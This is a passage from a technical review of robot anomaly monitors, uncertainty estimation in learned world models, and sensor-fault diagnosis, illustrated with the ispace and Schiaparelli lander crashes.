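Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, built a monitor that uses both history and many signals. It runs on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and checks the robot's joint and body sensors, but not its cameras, 50 times a second:

1. The researchers record normal movement in simulation and train a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, to reconstruct the sensor readings from a compressed summary of recent history. For walking, the network instead predicts each reading from the previous readings and action.
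2. For each signal, the network gives an expected value μ and a variance σ². Apart from a constant, the score for a reading o is ½[(o − μ)²/σ² + log σ²], so an error counts for more in a signal that is usually steady.
3. Three one-minute runs on the real robot set the thresholds. The monitor raises an alarm if any signal's score exceeds its highest calibration value by more than five standard deviations, or if the average over all signals exceeds a similar limit.
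4. A range check runs alongside the network.

The team then tested it on 15 normal runs and 63 runs with problems they introduced deliberately, including pushes, extra loads, motor failures, delays and sensor noise. The last two columns of the table come from simulations in which the researchers set each detector to raise a false alarm in 0.5% of normal runs.

| Detector | Problem runs caught, real robot | False alarms, real robot | AUROC, simulation | Problem runs caught, simulation |
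|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPT with range check | 56 of 63 | 1 of 15 | 0.92 | 72% |
| LSTM-VAE | 18 of 63 | 2 of 15 | 0.77 | 38% |
| Isolation Forest | 16 of 63 | 2 of 15 | 0.69 | 34% |
| Deep SVDD | 18 of 63 | 9 of 15 | 0.67 | 34% |

Counting false alarms by run makes sense at this speed, because a rate of 0.5% per reading would mean a false alarm every four seconds. The simulation results also show that AUROC can make a detector seem more useful than it is. The second-best detector scored a respectable 0.77 but missed 62% of the problem runs at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

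Checking each signal separately was the most important design choice. It raised detection in simulation by 14.3% compared with averaging over all signals, because a fault in one joint barely changes the average. Calibrating on the real robot accounts for harmless differences between the robot and the simulation, but could also make the monitor treat an existing fault as normal.

The real-robot test was so small that its one false alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 32%. Problems were also far more common in the test than they would be in use. If only one run in 100 had a problem and the measured rates held, about one alarm in eight would be correct.

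Robot monitors also need to be compared with simple alternatives. *EgoOddball* (2026) re-examined published results from Sentinel, a monitor for robots doing tasks such as pushing a chair. Failed attempts usually lasted longer than successful ones, so a timer that raised an alarm after a set time identified failures with a balanced accuracy of 0.89 to 1.00, where guessing scores 0.5. None of Sentinel's variants was clearly better than the timer. A quarter of the way through the time limit, when a warning would have been more useful, the accuracy of Sentinel's main score was only 0.49 to 0.63.

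## Judging where a learned world model can be trusted

The monitor on the humanoid robot used a network's predictions to check sensor readings. An agent can also use learned predictions to choose its actions, and it then relies on the model to predict what no sensor has measured yet.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward, a number that scores each step, as possible. In the model-based version, the agent also learns a world model from its experience. According to *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), one part of the model usually predicts the next state from the current state and action, and another predicts the reward. The agent feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one, producing a sequence called a rollout. It can compare the rollouts of several plans and carry out the best plan, or train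 its policy (the rule that picks an action in each state) on rollouts as if they were real experience. Both methods reduce the need for real trials, which may be slow, expensive or dangerous.

### Small errors compound

Suppose a model's prediction is off by 1 mm at every step, always in the same direction, and the system multiplies any existing error by a factor *a* each step. After *n* steps the error in millimetres is

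1 + a + a² + … + a<sup>n−1</sup>.

After 50 steps, the accumulated error is 10 mm if *a* is 0.9, 50 mm if *a* is 1, and about 1.2 metres if *a* is 1.1. After 10 steps, it is only 16 mm even if *a* is 1.1. Real models often do worse, because a slightly wrong predicted state may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next error larger.

Accuracy over a short horizon is a poor guide to accuracy over a long one. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model Training*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) trained models of a four-legged robot and measured error on a scale where always predicting the average state scores about 1. A model trained on 8-step rollouts had a lower error over 32 steps than one trained on 32-step rollouts (0.274 against 0.314). Over 160 steps, the model trained on 8-step rollouts had the higher error (0.458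 against 0.429).

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Choosing the plan with the highest score adds a second problem, because that score is likely to be too high. Suppose an agent scores 100 equally good plans, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest error gets the highest score, which is on average 2.5 too high. With 10 plans the average excess is 1.5, and with 10,000 it is 3.9, so the overestimate grows as the agent searches more plans.

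If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, the highest-scoring of 100 plans is on average 1.8 better than a typical plan, and its score is too high by another 1.8. Searching still helps, but the agent gets only half the improvement the score indicates.

A model's errors are usually larger in unfamiliar situations, so the search tends to pick plans that pass through them. Suppose 10 of the 100 equally good plans pass through states that the model has rarely seen, and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 5. The search then picks one of those 10 about 97% of the time, and the winning score is about 7.7 too high. Researchers call this model exploitation. Training a policy on rollouts has the same effect more gradually, since each update favours actions that the model overrates. An agent that keeps trying its policy in the real world collects data that correct the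 model, but in offline reinforcement learning the agent has only a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more.

### Four ways to use an ensemble

The usual warning sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. The models start from different random parameters, and each often trains on its own random sample of the data. They learn similar predictions where data are plentiful but can diverge where data are scarce, so a wide spread in their predictions suggests epistemic uncertainty.

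In a probabilistic ensemble, each member *i* predicts a mean μ<sub>i</sub> and a variance σ<sub>i</sub>² for the next state. The total variance of the combined prediction is

average of σ<sub>i</sub>² + variance of μ<sub>i</sub>.

The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. If five members predict positions of 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13 cm, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the two terms are 0.25 and 4, so almost all the uncertainty is epistemic.

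Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) used such an ensemble in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Their method, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), plans as follows:

1. It proposes many sequences of actions.
2. For each sequence, it makes several copies of the current state, called particles. It moves each particle forward by picking a member of the ensemble and drawing a random next state from that member's prediction.
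3. It averages the predicted reward over the particles.
4. It proposes new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process a few times.
5. It carries out only the first action of the winning sequence, observes the result and plans again.

On a simulated running task, PETS matched two leading methods that had no world model, using an eighth as much experience as one and a 125th as much as the other. But it doesn't penalise disagreement among its particles. If half of them predict that a plan will go very badly and half that it will go very well, PETS can still choose that plan if its average score is high enough.

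*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduces MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which limits the time that errors have to grow. MBPO starts rollouts from states the agent has actually visited, runs them for only a few steps, sometimes just one, and trains the policy on the results. On a simulated four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 steps in the environment as a leading model-free method did after 3 million.

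Two methods from 2020 address offline learning. MOPO, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here u estimates the model's uncertainty about action *a* in state *s*, and λ sets the weight given to that uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 8 per step for plan A, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and 12 for plan B, with an uncertainty of 3. The agent prefers B when λ is 1 (9 against 7.5) and A when λ is 2 (7 against 6). In the original version, u is the largest spread that any ensemble member predicts for the next state, so the penalty also rises with ordinary randomness.

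MOReL, by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, uses a hard limit instead. It measures the largest distance between any two members' predictions,

disc(s, a) = max<sub>i,j</sub> ‖f<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − f<sub>j</sub>(s, a)‖,

and if this exceeds a threshold, it ends the rollout in a state with a large negative reward. Both methods performed well against earlier ones on standard offline benchmarks. MOPO lets the agent take a risk if the predicted reward is high enough, while MOReL makes the agent avoid any step on which the models clearly disagree.

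### Cutting rollouts short

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) shows how much such a limit can matter. The researchers added a planner to policies already trained with MBPO, to help simulated robots cope with changes such as a heavier body or more friction. The planner looks for actions that still work if each predicted state turns out somewhat worse than expected. This search leads it into states where the model is unreliable, so it stops a rollout when MOReL's measure passes a threshold. On a robot-arm task, the planner with this rule coped better with the changes than the original policy did, but without the rule it did worse.

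Zymla and colleagues applied the idea to training the world model itself. Their model has five prediction heads, and a training rollout stops when the heads disagree more than they typically did when predicting two steps ahead at the end of a warm-up period. Rollouts last between 4 and 32 steps and lengthen as the model improves. This method reached the accuracy of fixed 32-step training with 72% less rollout computation, and the final model's error over 160 steps was 0.389, compared with 0.429.

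Zymla and colleagues also recorded the sequence of rollout lengths and trained new models on the same schedule without measuring disagreement. The new models did equally well, so the benefit came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them. Measuring disagreement helped find a good schedule without trial and error, but the result doesn't show that disagreement identified which individual rollouts were wrong.

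They also trained walking policies with a MOPO-style penalty. Without the penalty, policies earned more reward in rollouts but visited more uncertain states. As the penalty increased, the reward in rollouts fell and came closer to what the policies earned in the simulator.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar ground

Many newer world models compress each camera image, together with recent history, into a list of numbers called a latent state, and predict the next latent state instead of the next image. The ensemble methods above have been shown to work mostly on low-dimensional physical states, such as joint angles and speeds. Two studies from 2026 give reason to doubt that disagreement works as well on latent states.

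In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested the type of latent model used in the Dreamer family of agents. They trained it five times on each of four simulated tasks, along with an ensemble of five predictors. They then ran 50-step rollouts from the states where the ensemble's predictions differed least and from those where they differed most. To measure the real error, they trained a decoder to turn latent states into body positions and ran the same actions in the simulator for comparison.

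At first, disagreement was higher in rollouts from unfamiliar states than in rollouts from familiar ones, but it fell to the same level within a few steps, while the error in body position kept growing. In rollouts from familiar states, disagreement stayed low throughout, even though the error also grew.

Berger and colleagues explain this by a pull towards familiar latent states. If a simulated runner is about to fall, which is rare in the training data, the model may predict a return to a normal stride, because most of the recorded transitions lead there. Every member of the ensemble then predicts the next stride from that normal one, so their predictions largely agree even though the real runner has fallen.

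The states most common in the training data also tend to be the successful ones, because a competent policy generates more and more of that data. The model's rollouts consistently overestimated the reward, while its predictions were accurate when it received a new observation at every step. A policy trained on such rollouts would learn from rewards higher than its actions would actually produce.

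In a comparison model that predicted physical states directly, a rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable, and disagreement rose with the error. This supports the older methods in the setting they were designed for. The evidence for the pull itself is weaker, since it comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and Berger and colleagues call it an observation rather than a definitive finding.

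### Models with nothing to disagree about

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied a different design. A large pretrained image network supplies the features and stays fixed, while a small predictor on top of it learns how actions change the scene. In their task, a simulated pusher moves a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors and used a separate network to read the block's position from the features, so they could measure errors in pixels.

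They then changed the world partway through a run and compared each of 200 runs with an otherwise identical run without the change. The models predicted one step ahead from the last three real frames. The table shows how each quantity changed, where 1 means no change. The last column is the residual, measured in the network's features instead of pixels.

| Change | Error in block position | Disagreement | Residual |
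|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, so the block slides on | 2.79 | 0.77 | 2.08 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Sudden 80-pixel shove, at that step | 11.2 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, the models' predictions became much less accurate but differed less from one another. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Disagreement could not reflect the shove at the moment it happened, because the models had not yet received a frame that showed it. Two steps later, after they had received one, disagreement was 26% below normal. Disagreement rose most, by 13%, when the lighting changed and the physics stayed the same.

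Two tests traced the problem to the predictors ignoring how the block had moved between frames. First, a simple classifier using the same features could tell slippery frames from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.77, so the information was available. Second, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all sign of motion but changed the prediction error on the slippery floor by less than 3%. Replacing the earlier frames with frames from a different run raised the error by 6% to 65%, so the predictors did use what those frames contained.

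In the training data, friction never varied and the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current frame and the action nearly determined the next frame. All three predictors learned to rely on those two inputs, and none represented friction, the one thing that had changed. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that adding more varied members would help. They suggest predictors that estimate properties such as friction from recent motion, as some walking robots do.

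The experiment covers one task and three members, each trained with about 5% of the optimisation steps of the published model. The tests on motion gave the same result with the published model, so weak training doesn't explain the main finding. The simulation had no sensor noise. The experiment did not reproduce the pattern Berger and colleagues found, since disagreement kept rising over 50-step rollouts. The two studies used different kinds of models and may have found two separate weaknesses.

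### Where disagreement still helps

Neither study found disagreement useless. In Khan and Šiljak's normal runs, disagreement ranked one-step errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no correlation). By the fifteenth step of a rollout, the correlation had fallen to 0.22.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found a similar limit with five predictors of a simulated running robot. The correlation between the predictors' disagreement and their error was 0.678 when a policy trained for the task chose the actions. With random actions, it was 0.027, too small to distinguish from zero.

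For a new model, disagreement alone was a safer choice than disagreement combined with a measure of how far the input lies from the training data, like the distance scores used to detect unfamiliar single inputs. The combination slightly improved the ranking for the five predictors on which Vakalis developed it. When it was applied unchanged to two other kinds of model, the ranking got slightly worse, with the correlation falling from 0.776 to 0.756 in one case and from 0.417 to 0.388 in the other.

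Other common checks can be more misleading. Vakalis compared five sizes of a published world model and found that all of them predicted reward accurately. The largest was among the best at this, but it predicted the robot's motion worst and performed very badly when used for planning. In another family of models, the latent state recorded the robot's current speed well, but predictions of how an action would change that speed were worse than predicting no effect. Designers therefore need to test the predictions that the planner will use against the results of the same actions in the real environment or a simulator.

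### Separating a prediction from its evidence

A model can make a confident prediction from a lot of experience or from very little. LucidWM, which Wen, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026), keeps these cases apart without an ensemble. It applies to world models whose latent state consists of variables with a fixed number of possible values, K. For each variable, the network outputs an amount of evidence e<sub>i</sub> for each value. If S is the total evidence and W a constant, usually 2, the doubt and the predicted probabilities are

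u = W/(W + S)

P<sub>i</sub> = (1 − u)e<sub>i</sub>/S + u/K.

Evidence of 6, 2 and 0 for three possible values gives a doubt of 0.2 and probabilities of about 67%, 27% and 7%. Evidence of roughly 133, 53 and 13 gives the same probabilities but a doubt of 0.01. Entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a prediction is, depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same in both cases.

If each recorded transition counted as one unit of evidence, an action never tried in a given state would have a doubt of 1, falling to 0.2 after 8 tries and 0.01 after 198. Training a network doesn't produce such counts, so Wen and colleagues add a training penalty that pulls all evidence towards zero. Fitting the recorded transitions counteracts this pull where the agent has experience. They prove that this works when each combination of state and action has its own entry in a table. For a network, which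 shares its parameters across all combinations, they rely on experiments.

LucidWM then uses the doubt u at each predicted step to calculate trust in the rollout. Trust in one step is (1 − u)/0.99, where the divisor is 0.99 because u is never below 0.01, and trust in a rollout is the product over its steps. If an eight-step rollout has a doubt of 0.4 at steps 3 and 4 and 0.01 elsewhere, trust falls to 0.61 at step 3 and 0.37 at step 4, and stays there. This addresses the problem in *Biased Dreams*, because a rollout that passes through a doubtful step does not regain trust by returning to familiar states. When the agent compares plans, it multiplies each predicted reward by the trust at that step.

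Multiplying helped to find bad predictions. On a simulated running task, Wen and colleagues removed 32% of the error by discarding the 20% of predicted steps with the lowest trust, compared with 19% when they used only each step's own uncertainty. Discarding the latest steps also works well, because later steps are worse on average. To separate the effect of trust from that of depth, they compared steps at the same depth in ten runs. Discarding by trust removed 11% of the error, and discarding by entropy removed 3.6%.

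In one test, the alarm went off before each of 20 consecutive falls by a simulated running robot, a median of four steps ahead. An alarm based on entropy didn't warn of any of them. But the test covered only falls, so it didn't measure how often the alarm went off when no fall followed.

The best-known figure from the navigation test is weaker evidence. An agent in a maze walked into a dead end that the researchers had repainted after training. It reached its goal in 362 steps when it ignored its uncertainty, and in 190 steps when a rule made it turn round after three uncertain frames. These numbers come from a single pair of runs with the same network and random seed. The repainting had left every wall in place, so the agent turned back because of unfamiliar paint, which helped because the goal lay elsewhere. If the goal had been in the repainted area, the same rule would have led the agent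 away from it.

A larger test, on the survival game Crafter, gives a better idea of the practical benefit. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps, choosing plans by trust reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps, about 7%.

All the tests of LucidWM took place in simulation, and none involved a faulty sensor. They covered new rooms, repainted walls, nightfall and random actions, but not a change in physics that leaves the scene looking the same, such as the slippery floor on which Khan and Šiljak's ensemble failed.

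### A false reading of the present

Every method so far estimates uncertainty about the next state, given the current one. When a sensor fails, the current state may already be wrong. Suppose the tank's level sensor sticks at 240 cm while the true level rises to 290 cm, and the agent has five learned models of how the tank fills. Each receives 240 cm and predicts 241 cm a minute later. That prediction would be right for a tank at 240 cm, and the models agree on it because they had plenty of training data for that level. Adding more models doesn't help, because they all start from the same false reading.

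LucidWM has a related weakness. It adds the evidence from each new observation to the evidence behind its prediction, and Wen and colleagues prove that this can never raise the doubt. In the example with evidence of 6, 2 and 0, an observation that adds 4 units to the first value lowers the doubt from 0.2 to 0.14. One that adds 4 units to the third value, which had no support, lowers it just as much, because the doubt, unlike the probabilities, depends only on the total evidence. A familiar-looking picture from a frozen camera could therefore make a false state appear better supported.

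Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, observed ensemble agreement of this kind on a real robot arm. The arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a safety filter could override actions the world model predicted would fail. The researchers replayed recorded throws and fed the model observations ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old. In the run they show in detail, ensemble disagreement stayed below its alarm threshold although the predictions were wrong. They suggest this happened because the old observations still looked like ordinary training data. The same ensemble did well when the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, because that movement was unfamiliar.

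Their own filter uses the prediction error that it observes:

1. It predicts the next latent state, then measures the distance between this and the state inferred from the observation that arrives.
2. From recent distances, it calculates a radius that should cover most errors, in this case 80%. If errors exceed the radius too often, it widens the radius, up to a limit set from earlier recordings.
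3. It searches within that radius of the next predicted state for the least safe state, and judges the proposed action by that state.
4. If the result is too dangerous, it switches to a backup policy.

When observations were delayed, this filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. The robot's actions no longer matched the delayed images, so the prediction error stayed high and the filter became more cautious. The filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the alternatives but within the 67 milliseconds available.

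An agent can observe its model's prediction error only after acting, so it can't use that error to avoid the first bad step. Cao and Bansal offer no formal guarantee of safety. The error also reveals a false reading only if the reading conflicts with the prediction. If the arm is at rest when its camera freezes, the model predicts an unchanged picture and the fault goes undetected. The same happens with a level sensor that has had a constant bias since before filling began, because its readings rise just as the models predict.

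## Telling a broken sensor from a changed world

When a reading conflicts with a prediction, the agent can tell only that one of them is wrong. If the sensor has failed, the agent should ignore it and rely on the prediction. If the world has changed, the agent should rely on the reading instead, because that sensor may be the only one that registers the change.

### How the verdict depends on expectations

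Suppose a spacecraft is descending towards the Moon and its laser altimeter suddenly shows 3 km more than predicted. Either the altimeter has failed or the ground below has dropped by 3 km. The designers estimate that the altimeter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during the descent, and that one failure in ten would look like this. The probability of a failure that produces such a jump is therefore 0.0001. If q is the probability that the route crosses a 3 km drop, the probability that the altimeter has failed is approximately

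0.0001 / (0.0001 + q).

| Designers' estimate of q | Probability that the altimeter has failed |
|---|---|
| One in a million (a flat plain) | 99% |
| One in 10,000 | 50% |
| One in 100 | 1% |
| 90% (the route crosses a crater rim) | 0.01% |

The reading is the same in every row. It strongly suggests a fault over a plain, but it is what a working altimeter should show over a crater rim.

Later readings can correct a poor estimate of q. Suppose the readings after the jump fall smoothly as the spacecraft descends, and each stretch of smooth readings is ten times as likely with a working altimeter as with a failed one. If the probability of a fault starts at 99%, it drops to 91% after one stretch, 50% after two and 9% after three. A fault that adds a constant 3 km would also give smooth readings, so this evidence can't rule it out. If the designers set q to zero, the probability of a fault stays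 at 100% whatever the altimeter shows next. Software that permanently rejects a sensor after one large jump has the same effect.

### Two crashes with a working altimeter

The first lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace crashed on 26 April 2023, Japanese time, after its software wrongly treated a real change in altitude as a sensor fault. Early in the descent, according to SpaceNews, the altitude calculated from the lander's motion sensors agreed with its laser altimeter. When the lander crossed the rim of Atlas crater, where it was due to land, the measured altitude rose by about 3 km and the software stopped using the altimeter. ispace (2023) found that the estimated altitude reached zero when the lander was still about 5 km up. The lander kept descending at about 1 metre a second until it ran out of fuel, then fell and hit the surface at over 100 metres a second.

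ispace had included this filter deliberately, to keep the lander stable if the altimeter failed. The original landing site was a plain with few craters, where a sudden 3 km rise would probably have meant a fault. The company changed the site after the main design review in February 2021. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, reports that it chose the site in Atlas only a month before the launch in December 2022, and that it had tested extensively for the earlier site. The change moved the lander from the top row of the table to the bottom one, but the filter still suited the plain.

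Removing the filter would also have been risky, because altimeters fail. ispace's second lander crashed in June 2025 after its laser range finder produced valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down. ispace (2025) traced the delay to the hardware, probably a range finder that had deteriorated or had never performed as well as expected.

Schiaparelli, a test lander built for the European Space Agency (ESA), crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, the report of the official inquiry, gives the sequence:

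1. The parachute opened, and the capsule swung so fast that one gyroscope reached the top of its range. Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018), in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction*, put this limit at about 187.5° a second and the saturation at one second.
2. While the motion unit signalled that it was saturated, the software assumed that the capsule was turning steadily at the maximum rate. In fact it was swinging back and forth. The estimated orientation ended up about 165° wrong, which would have meant that the capsule was almost upside down.
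3. Almost a minute after the parachute opened, the radar came on and correctly measured the distance to the ground. To get the altitude, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the estimated tilt. The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would give an altitude of −3.9 km.
4. The software compared the radar with the estimate from the motion sensors, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. It then used the radar anyway, because the capsule could not land without it.
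5. The negative altitude met the conditions for releasing the parachute and then for shutting off the thrusters. They fired for 3 seconds instead of the 30 planned, a figure from ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017). The capsule fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres a second.

The designers thought the saturation signal would last 15 milliseconds, which at the maximum rate would have added only about 3° of error. Nobody measured its duration when the unit was delivered. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded if the signal had lasted 15 milliseconds.

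ispace's software responded to the disagreement by rejecting the altimeter, while Schiaparelli's kept using it. Keeping the correct sensor did not help Schiaparelli, because the software combined its reading with a wrong estimate of the capsule's orientation. The gyroscope was working normally, but the capsule rotated faster than it could measure, and the software handled the result badly. Both landers crashed because their designers had prepared for a faulty altimeter but not for an error in the estimate used to check it. An agent that finds a conflict therefore has to consider errors in its own calculations as well as a broken sensor or a changed world.

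### Giving each fault its own pattern

Engineers can make faults easier to isolate by calculating several residuals, each from a different set of instruments. Suppose a tank has two level sensors and a flow meter on its inlet. The agent can compare each sensor's reading with the other's and with the level predicted from the inflow.

| Cause | A against B | A against the inflow | B against the inflow |
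|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A is wrong | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Sensor B is wrong | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| The flow meter is wrong | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| The tank is leaking | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

The pattern identifies a faulty level sensor, but it can't distinguish a faulty flow meter from a leak. If the meter shows enough inflow to raise the level by 1 cm a minute and both level sensors show a rise of 0.8 cm a minute, the meter may be overstating the inflow by the equivalent of 0.2 cm a minute, or the tank may be leaking that much.

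The Schiaparelli inquiry ruled out a gyroscope fault by comparing the gyroscopes with the accelerometers. The motion unit was not at the capsule's centre of gravity, so its accelerometers also responded to rotation. The rotation calculated from the accelerometers matched the gyroscope readings well, so the violent swinging was real.

An agent can also run a bank of models, each for a different possible cause, and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each model as readings arrive. Suppose one model predicts a level of 240 cm, another predicts 238 cm, and the sensor's random error has a standard deviation of 1 cm. A reading of 238 cm is 7.4 times as likely under the second model. Two such readings, if their errors are independent, turn even odds into about 55 to 1 in favor of the second model.

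A bank of models can compare only the causes that its designers included. If the true cause is missing, most of the probability goes to whichever wrong model fits best. Designers can add a model for "something else", which makes vague predictions and gains probability when all the specific models fit poorly. Schiaparelli's designers had in effect considered only one explanation for a disagreement, a faulty radar.

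### Making a known change

When the existing data can't separate two causes, the agent can sometimes produce better data by adding a test signal to reveal faults. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) calls this active fault diagnosis. In passive diagnosis, the agent only watches normal operation.

For the tank, the agent could close the inlet for ten minutes:

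- If the tank is leaking at 0.2 cm a minute, both level readings fall by about 2 cm and the flow meter shows zero.
- If the meter has a constant offset, the levels hold steady and the meter still shows a flow of 0.2 cm a minute.
- If the meter reads 25% too high, the levels hold steady and the meter shows zero.

The choice of test can greatly affect how quickly a fault is exposed. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) tried 196 different constant inputs on a system with the same fault. Some exposed the fault in a single step, while others needed at least 42. A test can also interfere with the task. The tank stops filling while the inlet is closed, and a lander on its final approach may not have enough time or fuel for a test.

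No test can separate two faults if they would produce the same readings whatever the agent did. Formally, faults F₁ and F₂ are indistinguishable if

P(x | u, F₁) = P(x | u, F₂)

for every possible sequence of readings x and every sequence of actions u that the agent is allowed to take. Each new reading then multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so their ratio never moves from where the designers set it. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) has to exclude a similar case. Its result about the best test holds only if at least one permitted action scores above zero on the measure that the method optimises.

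Suppose the tank had only sensor A, and its reading fell by 0.2 cm a minute with the inlet closed. The sensor could be drifting or the tank could be leaking. Opening the inlet would raise the reading equally in both cases, so moving the valve would not show which was happening while the tank stayed partly full. A second level sensor would, because a leak would lower both readings and drift in A would lower only A's.

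### Dropping the most surprising sensor

A learned world model can also isolate sensor faults. Zollicoffer and colleagues measure the surprise a reading causes by comparing the model's estimate of the latent state before and after the reading:

surprise = KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)].

Here p is the distribution that the model predicts for the latent state z from its history h, and q is the distribution after it has also seen the reading x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two are the same and grows as they differ. The agent uses this measure to choose its sensors at every step:

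1. It feeds in each sensor alone, with the others blanked out, and records the surprise.
2. It returns to the full set and blanks the most surprising sensor, then the next as well, and so on, measuring the surprise each time.
3. It acts on the version with the lowest surprise.

With seven sensors, this takes 14 evaluations instead of the 128 needed to cover every combination. During training, the researchers blank out sensors at random so that the model learns to work without them.

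In a driving simulator, this agent generally scored higher than the alternatives when up to five sensors failed. It had more trouble with delayed images, and its performance fell almost steadily as the delay grew. At least one sensor was unaffected in every experiment, so the tests don't show what happens when all of them fail together. Several of the sensors were overhead maps drawn by the simulator, which are easier to use than the sensors on a real car.

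The method's main danger is that it judges sensors against the agent's prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the agent may discard accurate sensors because their readings are the most surprising. On ispace's lander, a rule like this could have rejected the altimeter for the same reason the filter did. Each rejection also leaves the agent with less evidence to correct its next prediction.

Zollicoffer and colleagues use a different rule for an agent with one sensor. The agent rejects an image that its model reconstructs unusually badly and continues from the model's prediction, which they acknowledge can drift from the true state. They also tried replacing this rule with a classifier trained to recognise one kind of image noise. With three-quarters of the images corrupted, the classifier scored 572 on that noise, while a rule based on surprise scored 242. With glare, which the classifier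 had not seen in training, it scored −578 and the surprise rule scored 100. A detector built for a known fault can do much better than a surprise rule on that fault but much worse on others.

The paper says little about real changes in the world and treats its tests of them as outside its main scope. In the survival game Crafter, the researchers made harmless-looking cows attack and turned the grass yellow. Dropping inputs appeared to help, but the best way to drop them depended on the change.

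### Diagnosing and repairing a walking robot

In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) looked for faulty sensors by examining how a robot's controller reacted to them. They used a simulated four-legged Go2 robot and a trained walking policy that they could not change. When the gyroscope that measures turning had a constant error of 0.3 radians (about 17°) a second, the robot failed to walk properly in all 16 runs. The policy was probably correcting for a turn that wasn't happening.

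Their monitor works as follows:

1. A simple model learns to imitate the policy's commands. It splits each command into a regular walking rhythm and a correction, and splits the correction into a contribution from each sensor.
2. The monitor flags a correction if it differs by more than two standard deviations from what is normal at that point in the stride.
3. It blames the sensor whose contribution pushes the flagged corrections furthest in the abnormal direction.
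4. It repairs that sensor's input. If the reading normally varies with the stride, the monitor substitutes the healthy average for that moment. Otherwise, it gradually estimates a constant error and subtracts it.

The table compares ways of choosing the sensor to repair. Every row except the first used the same repair method. A run counted as walking if the robot stayed upright for 20 seconds and kept close to the commanded velocity.

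| How the sensor was chosen | Faults identified, of 37 | Runs walking, of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 259 |
| Most unusual reading for that point in the stride | 8 | 248 |
| Boosted decision trees imitating the policy | 5 | 277 |
| Sensitivity of the policy, which requires access to its internals | 33 | 408 |
| The monitor described above | 27 | 429 |
| The researchers supplied the correct answer | 37 | 451 |

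Choosing the sensor with the most unusual readings did no better than leaving the fault alone, probably because one bad sensor makes the whole robot move strangely, so healthy sensors also produce unusual readings. The decision trees imitated the policy's normal commands as accurately as the monitor's model did, but they were much worse at finding faults.

In these comparisons, the methods diagnosed each fault from earlier runs and repaired it in new ones. When the monitor had to detect, diagnose and repair the fault within a single run, 382 of the 640 runs produced walking. It raised no alarm in 64 runs without a sensor fault, including some with a sudden push, so it did not flag those brief real disturbances as sensor faults. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

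The average gain is probably too high, because the researchers picked ten of the faults partly for the monitor's early success on them. On the nine of these used in the repair tests, the share of runs in which the robot walked rose from 32% to 76%. On the other eleven faults, it rose from 47% to 60%. The study also didn't test a lasting change in the world, such as a heavy load or a slippery floor. If the monitor mistook such a change for a sensor fault, the repair would replace a correct reading with an average from normal walking.

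*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that retrains itself without first diagnosing whether a sensor has broken or the world has changed. The policy combines several networks trained to control the same robot, each with a different random part of the sensor data hidden. Each network outputs an action and an estimate of its uncertainty, and the combined action gives more weight to networks with lower uncertainty. After every step, the method adjusts each network to bring its action closer to the combined one.

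An offset of 0.1 in one leg-angle sensor stopped a simulated four-legged robot from moving. Ensembles whose networks were each trained on 50% or 70% of the data recovered almost their original performance over 100 episodes of retraining. An ensemble whose networks were each trained on all the data did not recover, and no ensemble recovered without retraining. After a different joint sensor went dead, the 50% ensemble recovered only partly.

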